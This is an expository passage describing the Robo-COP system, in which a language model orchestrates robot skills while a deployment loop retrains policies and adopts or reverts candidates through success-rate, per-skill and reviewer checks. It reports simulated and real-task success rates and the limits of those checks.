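Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment*, check for such losses skill by skill. In their system, Robo-COP, a language model completes robot tasks by calling either scripted movements or a learned policy. The loop divides each run into skills and keeps the successful ones as training data, even from failed runs. Once it has enough data, it trains a candidate policy, starting each time from the original pretrained model. This limits how much damage can build up over many updates, but the candidate can lose a skill that an earlier update had taught.

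The candidate next serves for a trial period while the incumbent stays available as a fallback. The loop adopts it only if it meets three conditions:

- The robot's overall success rate is no more than a set margin below the recent rate.
- The candidate completes each skill that earlier updates added about as often as the incumbent does.
- A language model that reviews the records finds that the candidate has learned the skills it trained for.

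Overall success alone would not be enough, because the fallback can finish a task after the candidate has failed. If the candidate does not meet a condition, the loop returns to the old policy.

On ten simulated tasks, success from new starting positions was 73.8% with Robo-COP, 64.8% with a policy that never changed and 65.8% with one that trained every 30 runs and adopted every update unchecked. The eight-point gap between Robo-COP and the unchecked version doesn't measure the effect of the checks alone, because Robo-COP also decides when to train. On three real tasks, success was 50.0% with Robo-COP and 38.3% with the unchanged policy. Each method had one learning run per task.

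The language model's notes about a policy also need correcting whenever the loop adopts or reverts a candidate. If the candidate dropped several cups during its trial, the notes may contain advice against using the learned policy for cups, which would be wrong for the restored incumbent. If the loop adopts the candidate, old warnings may describe failures that the new policy no longer makes. Zhang and colleagues mark such advice as unverified after every adoption or reversion, so that later runs test it again.

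The skill checks leave two gaps. They cover a skill only if the candidate used it often enough during the trial, so a rarely used skill can disappear undetected. They also cover only the skills that earlier updates added, so the loop detects damage to the original policy's abilities only if overall success falls.
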